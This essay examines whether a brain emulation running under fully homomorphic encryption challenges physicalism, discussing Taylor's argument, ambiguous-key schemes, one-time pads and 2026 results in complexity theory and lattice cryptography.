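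A mailing-list post called *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* asks how such a mind could know its own mental states without the key. But the emulated Nadia doesn't find out that her finger hurts by reading the computer's memory. In an ordinary emulation, later states depend on earlier ones in the right way, and encryption preserves this dependence.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy rejects step 4. In a comment on Aaronson's later post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Kosoy proposes that a program counts as running only if different outputs from it would make a difference to the physical history of the universe. What would make a difference depends on the person's own model of the world. Someone who doesn't know the key can't predict how their behaviour would show up in the encrypted digits, so they should expect to experience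 nothing inside the encryption. But Kosoy allows that this may change if they know the key. Whether Nadia's emulated finger hurt could then depend on whether she had memorised a long number beforehand, which is hard to believe.

### Whether the code would hold

Step 5 needs homomorphic encryption that can run any program and that no computer can break in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that such encryption exists. If P = NP, it doesn't, because roughly speaking a computer could then quickly find any solution it can quickly check, and it can quickly check whether a key fits. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that such encryption exists, because the encryption relies on problems that are hard in typical cases, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in typical ones.

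AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, but not P ≠ NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and a traditional warm-up for it. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Computing it takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications as the table grows. The result does not directly show how hard it is to find keys. On 3 December, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that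 Aaronson is more hopeful and feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

Most homomorphic encryption relies on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. A central problem in this field, *learning with errors*, is to find a secret list of numbers from many sums that are each slightly wrong. The errors serve the same purpose as 2r in the toy. In 2024 Aaronson warned that a full quantum solution to this problem would let anyone with a large enough quantum computer break many homomorphic schemes.

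On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on versions of the problem that have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, puts the attack's running time at roughly n raised to a multiple of log n, where n measures the size of the problem. This still grows faster than any polynomial. If n is 1,024, for example, n³ is 2³⁰, n to the power log₂ n is 2¹⁰⁰, and 2 to the power n is 2¹⁰²⁴. So even these versions could serve in Taylor's argument, though by a smaller margin, and CIRG expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the extra structure, and homomorphic encryption can use those.

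According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography and the NSA's call* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have also found unpublished weaknesses in other encryption that protects the internet. The companies say these weaknesses don't affect the new American standards, which use lattices. As of early December 2026, then, it is still unproved that secure homomorphic encryption is possible, though most cryptographers find the assumption plausible.

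### Three ways out

If the assumption and Taylor's other steps are true, the encrypted Nadia believes she has burned her finger, and nobody can efficiently infer this from physics. Taylor then asks whether anyone could efficiently infer it from *everything* that is real, which may include more than physics describes. She sees three possibilities.

On the first, the mind exceeds reality, because one can't efficiently work out even from all that exists that Nadia seems to see a kettle. On the second, reality can compute more than physics can. Taylor points out that creatures in the Game of Life might send each other messages in a code that no computer inside their grid could quickly break, but that we could break with a quantum computer outside it. Our universe might similarly run on something more powerful than itself. On the third, reality contains information that physics leaves out, perhaps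 about large-scale patterns, and one could use it to work out Nadia's thoughts quickly.

Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems, though it raises the question of why we find ourselves in a universe with such modest computing power. She accepts that one of the last two options is probably true and concludes that strict physicalism is false.

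Physicalists hold that the physical facts ground the mental facts, and they can object that Taylor has already assumed that the physical facts determine them. J Bostock, commenting on Taylor's post, finds the first option the most natural and sees no reason why someone who knew the state of a brain should be able to work out its contents efficiently. So the argument needs a reason why efficiency should matter.

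Taylor gives two reasons. The first is that if the physical state fixes Nadia's thoughts only through a very hard calculation, it is as if something has to search through the possible keys to produce her experience, and there is nowhere for this search to happen. The second is that the encrypted mind might know the key, or the solution to a problem that no outsider could solve, and it seems wrong to say that what it knows isn't there in reality. In discussion with readers, Taylor added that if our experiences come from some process, we should expect it to be fairly efficient. When we see the result of a hard calculation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume that a computer somewhere did the work.

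But a computer *did* do the work that produced Nadia's thoughts. It added and multiplied encrypted numbers, and each step of the emulation took only a manageable number of these operations. Someone outside who wants to know what she is thinking has to search for the key, but neither Nadia nor the computer needs it. She also can't solve problems that the computer couldn't otherwise solve. If she knows the answer to a very hard one, either she worked it out with the usual amount of computation or the engineers put it into her memory before they encrypted it.

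Taylor could reply that something must still connect the encrypted digits with the thoughts, and that this connection seems to need a search. That would be true if grounding were a process that takes time and effort, but it doesn't seem to be one. If the physical facts make New York a city, nothing has to calculate that it is a city before it becomes one.

### Rainbows and burnt keys

One reader of Taylor's post compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air and the light fixes how a rainbow looks to someone standing in a field. It may be impossible to calculate its exact appearance in polynomial time from a list of particles, but nobody concludes that rainbows are something beyond physics. On this view, the mistake is to confuse *determining* a fact with making it possible to *reconstruct* that fact.

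Taylor replied that it isn't clear that a rainbow is hard to calculate, since it isn't encrypted. Similarly, she said that although it is hard to predict where a turbulent river will flow next, it is fairly easy to work out its present currents from the present positions and speeds of its molecules. If the appearance of a rainbow turned out to be hard to infer, she would count it as part of the puzzle, because appearances are mental too.

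Taylor's reply deals with the example but doesn't answer the distinction. She later said that reduction to physics works for a reasoner with unlimited computing power and fails only for a limited one, which comes close to conceding that the physical facts settle the mental ones. She also can't require everything real to be efficiently computable, because, as one reader pointed out and she agreed, that rule would exclude many things. One example is the nth digit of an uncomputable number, where n is the number of atoms in a table. Facts like this don't trouble her because nobody observes them, whereas Nadia has access to her own thoughts. But that makes the rule look more like a special condition for minds than a general condition on what is real.

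Others suggested that physics does contain the key. When the engineers burned it, the information went into the smoke and heat, so someone who knew the whole history of the universe would know what the paper said. Taylor replied that the heat might have fallen into a black hole. Her better answer, already in the original post, is that Nadia's present experience shouldn't depend on the distant past except through traces it has left in the computer. The right digits might even have entered the memory by chance, in which case nobody ever had a key. Her point about the past seems correct, and it matters for the inferability requirement, which lets the reasoner use only truths about the grounds. If the present state of the computer grounds Nadia's pain, the engineers' old notes aren't part of the base.

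Another proposal was that an observer could enter the encrypted emulation and look. Many homomorphic schemes have a public key, which lets anyone encrypt data, and a secret key for decrypting it. Aaronson describes a case from the physicist Daniel Gottesman in which Alice has some encrypted emails and only the public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload and lets it read the emails inside the encryption. If the encrypted Alice has experiences, she can easily read the emails, but she can't tell anyone outside what they contain, because her words come out encrypted. A copy of an outside observer could visit the emulated Nadia in the same way.

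The reader who proposed this later doubted that it would work for every scheme, since one may not be able to work out the public key from what the machine needs to run. Taylor thought the proposal left her argument intact anyway, because the visitor is no longer working from the physical facts alone. But Gottesman's case is still a problem for the idea that efficient inferability distinguishes what is real, because the same email is easy to read from inside the encryption and nearly impossible to read from outside.

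### Trying every key

The inferability requirement does not require the inference to be efficient. A reasoner with no limit on its number of steps can try each possible key, decrypt the computer's states with it, and check whether the result behaves like a program.

In the toy scheme, the reasoner can detect many wrong keys from the arithmetic. Suppose it tries 61. Dividing 714 by 61 leaves 43, and dividing 509 by 61 leaves 21, so both numbers decrypt to 1. Their sum should decrypt to 0, because "exclusive or" gives 0 for two 1s. But dividing 1,223 by 61 leaves 3, which decrypts to 1, so under the key 61 the machine isn't computing "exclusive or". A few keys near 101 also fit these two numbers, but the reasoner can rule them out with the billions of other numbers in memory.

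A 1,000-bit key has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰¹. No real computer could try them all, but the number is finite. An ideal reasoner who can take any finite number of steps therefore succeeds with Nadia's encrypted emulation, even though it fails with U, the pattern in the Game of Life that never dies out.

Encryption therefore doesn't threaten the requirement as Chalmers and others understand it, but it is a more serious problem for a version for polynomially bounded reasoners. In the Game of Life, one could defend that version by insisting that only the present cells ground the present pattern. That defence fails for the encrypted emulation, because the reasoner is given the complete present state of the computer and its wiring and still can't efficiently find out which emulation the computer is running now. If the physical facts ground the fact that it is running Nadia's, and the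 encryption is secure, then grounded facts need not be efficiently inferable even from grounds that exist at the same time.

An encrypted chess program would give the same result, so consciousness isn't needed. Adele Lopez makes a similar point in a comment on Taylor's post, suggesting a simulated robot with sensors in place of a conscious mind. Taylor prefers minds because a hidden pain is harder to dismiss as not really there than a hidden game of chess.

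Once the reasoner has found the key, it knows what it would have known about the unencrypted emulation. It must still infer the pain from the computation, which is as hard as it would have been without the encryption. Someone who thinks that no reasoner could infer Nadia's pain from her neurons will think the same about the encrypted emulation, for the same reasons. So encryption makes the reasoner do a very long calculation, but it doesn't widen the explanatory gap.

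This also counts against using efficiency to refute physicalism. If P = NP, a polynomially bounded reasoner could find the key, and Taylor's puzzle about Nadia would disappear. If efficiency were the test, whether Nadia's pain is wholly physical would depend on an open problem about algorithms and on how powerful a computer our universe allows, and neither seems relevant to the nature of pain.

### One computation, two minds

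If we tried every key, one might reveal Nadia with a burnt finger and another might reveal someone else. A reader asked Taylor whether we should then count both minds.

Taylor replied that this is very unlikely to happen by accident if the key is short. A record of Nadia's emulation might contain a billion billion bits, and only a tiny fraction of the possible records of that length describe anything like a working brain. A 1,000-bit key has only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, so nearly all the wrong keys will produce noise.

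It can happen on purpose, however. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, use a simpler scheme without random errors, in which one encrypts a bit by adding a multiple of the key and decrypts it by taking the remainder. They choose encrypted numbers that have one meaning under the key 3 and another under the key 5:

| Encrypted number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
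|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

With these four numbers, we can encrypt any two messages of equal length as a single list. Wegloop and Vach prove that suitable numbers exist for any two different prime keys. They admit that the scheme isn't secure, but it is homomorphic. The computer performs the same operations whichever key we have in mind.

Suppose a program imitates a particular person perfectly. We give it a single encrypted input, which under one key is a video of somebody asking "What is your name?" and under another is a video of a cat playing with yarn. The output also has two meanings, each matching what the person would have done in response to the corresponding video. If whatever behaves like this person has the same experiences, then this one computation is both an experience of being asked a question and an experience of watching a cat.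 Wegloop and Vach take this to be a contradiction and conclude that no computer program can reproduce the experiences of a given human. They leave open whether computers might have experiences of some other kind.

They consider the reply that the experience depends on where the encrypted input came from. But the same list of numbers might have come from either video or from a random number generator, so nobody could tell which experience the computer was having.

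A better reply, which Wegloop and Vach also discuss, is that the computer runs two minds, one for each experience. They object that we would then have to find minds everywhere. For any program, a large enough box of shaking sand contains grains whose starting positions happen to match the program's input and whose positions at some later time happen to match its output.

This objection fails for the reason Chalmers gave about the rock. The grains match a single run of the program, but wouldn't have matched it if the input had been different. The ambiguous computer is much better organised. If we change a 10 in its memory to 15, the bit under the key 3 changes from 1 to 0, the bit under the key 5 stays the same, and the rest of each computation responds correctly. Adding or multiplying two whole numbers always adds or multiplies their remainders under both keys, so the computer is doing two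 calculations at once. It is much like a machine that stores one emulation in the left half of each memory cell and another in the right half. Not every key reveals a mind. Under the key 7, for example, 10 leaves a remainder of 3, which isn't a bit.

So an ideal reasoner who tried every key would correctly find two emulations. If computation grounds experience, the machine has two streams of experience, and the contradiction disappears. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that computation grounds experience, but that reason isn't much stronger than the existing worry that one machine runs many computations at once.

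### A code with every decoding

One kind of encryption does defeat a reasoner with unlimited time. In a *one-time pad*, the key is a list of random bits as long as the message, and we encrypt by taking the "exclusive or" of each bit of the message with the corresponding bit of the key. Suppose the encrypted message is 1011. The key 0010 turns it into 1001, and the key 1111 turns it into 0100. Exactly one key produces each possible four-bit message, so trying all the keys yields every such message and no way to tell which is correct. Taylor's argument about short keys doesn't help, since this key is as long as the message.

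Suppose the engineers record Nadia's emulation as she burns her finger, encrypt the recording with a one-time pad and destroy the pad. One key would decrypt the digits to that recording, but another would decrypt them to a recording of her enjoying a swim. An ideal reasoner who knew only the encrypted digits couldn't infer that they record a burn.

The digits don't by themselves ground the fact that they record a burn, because on the usual view full grounds necessitate what they ground, and exactly the same digits could have recorded the swim. The full ground must also include how the engineers made the recording, and a reasoner who knew that could infer what the digits record. So this case doesn't refute the inferability requirement. Even without encryption, a recording seems a poor candidate for being in pain, because its later parts don't depend on its earlier ones. Any pain would have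 occurred while the emulation was running.

The harder case would be an emulation that runs while encrypted with a one-time pad, and the simple pad doesn't allow this. The computer can take the "exclusive or" of two encrypted bits, and the result decrypts correctly with the "exclusive or" of their two keys. But a brain emulation also needs an operation like "and", which the computer can't compute because the right steps depend on the key, which it doesn't have. If both key bits are 0, it should multiply the encrypted bits as they are, but if the second key bit is 1, it should first flip the second encrypted bit.

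Cryptographers can get round this with two computers. The first holds the random key bits and the second holds the encrypted bits. They exchange messages whenever the program needs to compute an "and", using extra random bits that someone prepared in advance. Each computer's memory is compatible with every possible state of Nadia's emulation, so a reasoner who knew the contents of only one would learn nothing about what she was feeling, however long it worked. But the two computers run the emulation together, so the physical facts that make it true that the emulation is running include the states of both. A reasoner who knew both could recover the emulation's state just by combining the bits in pairs.
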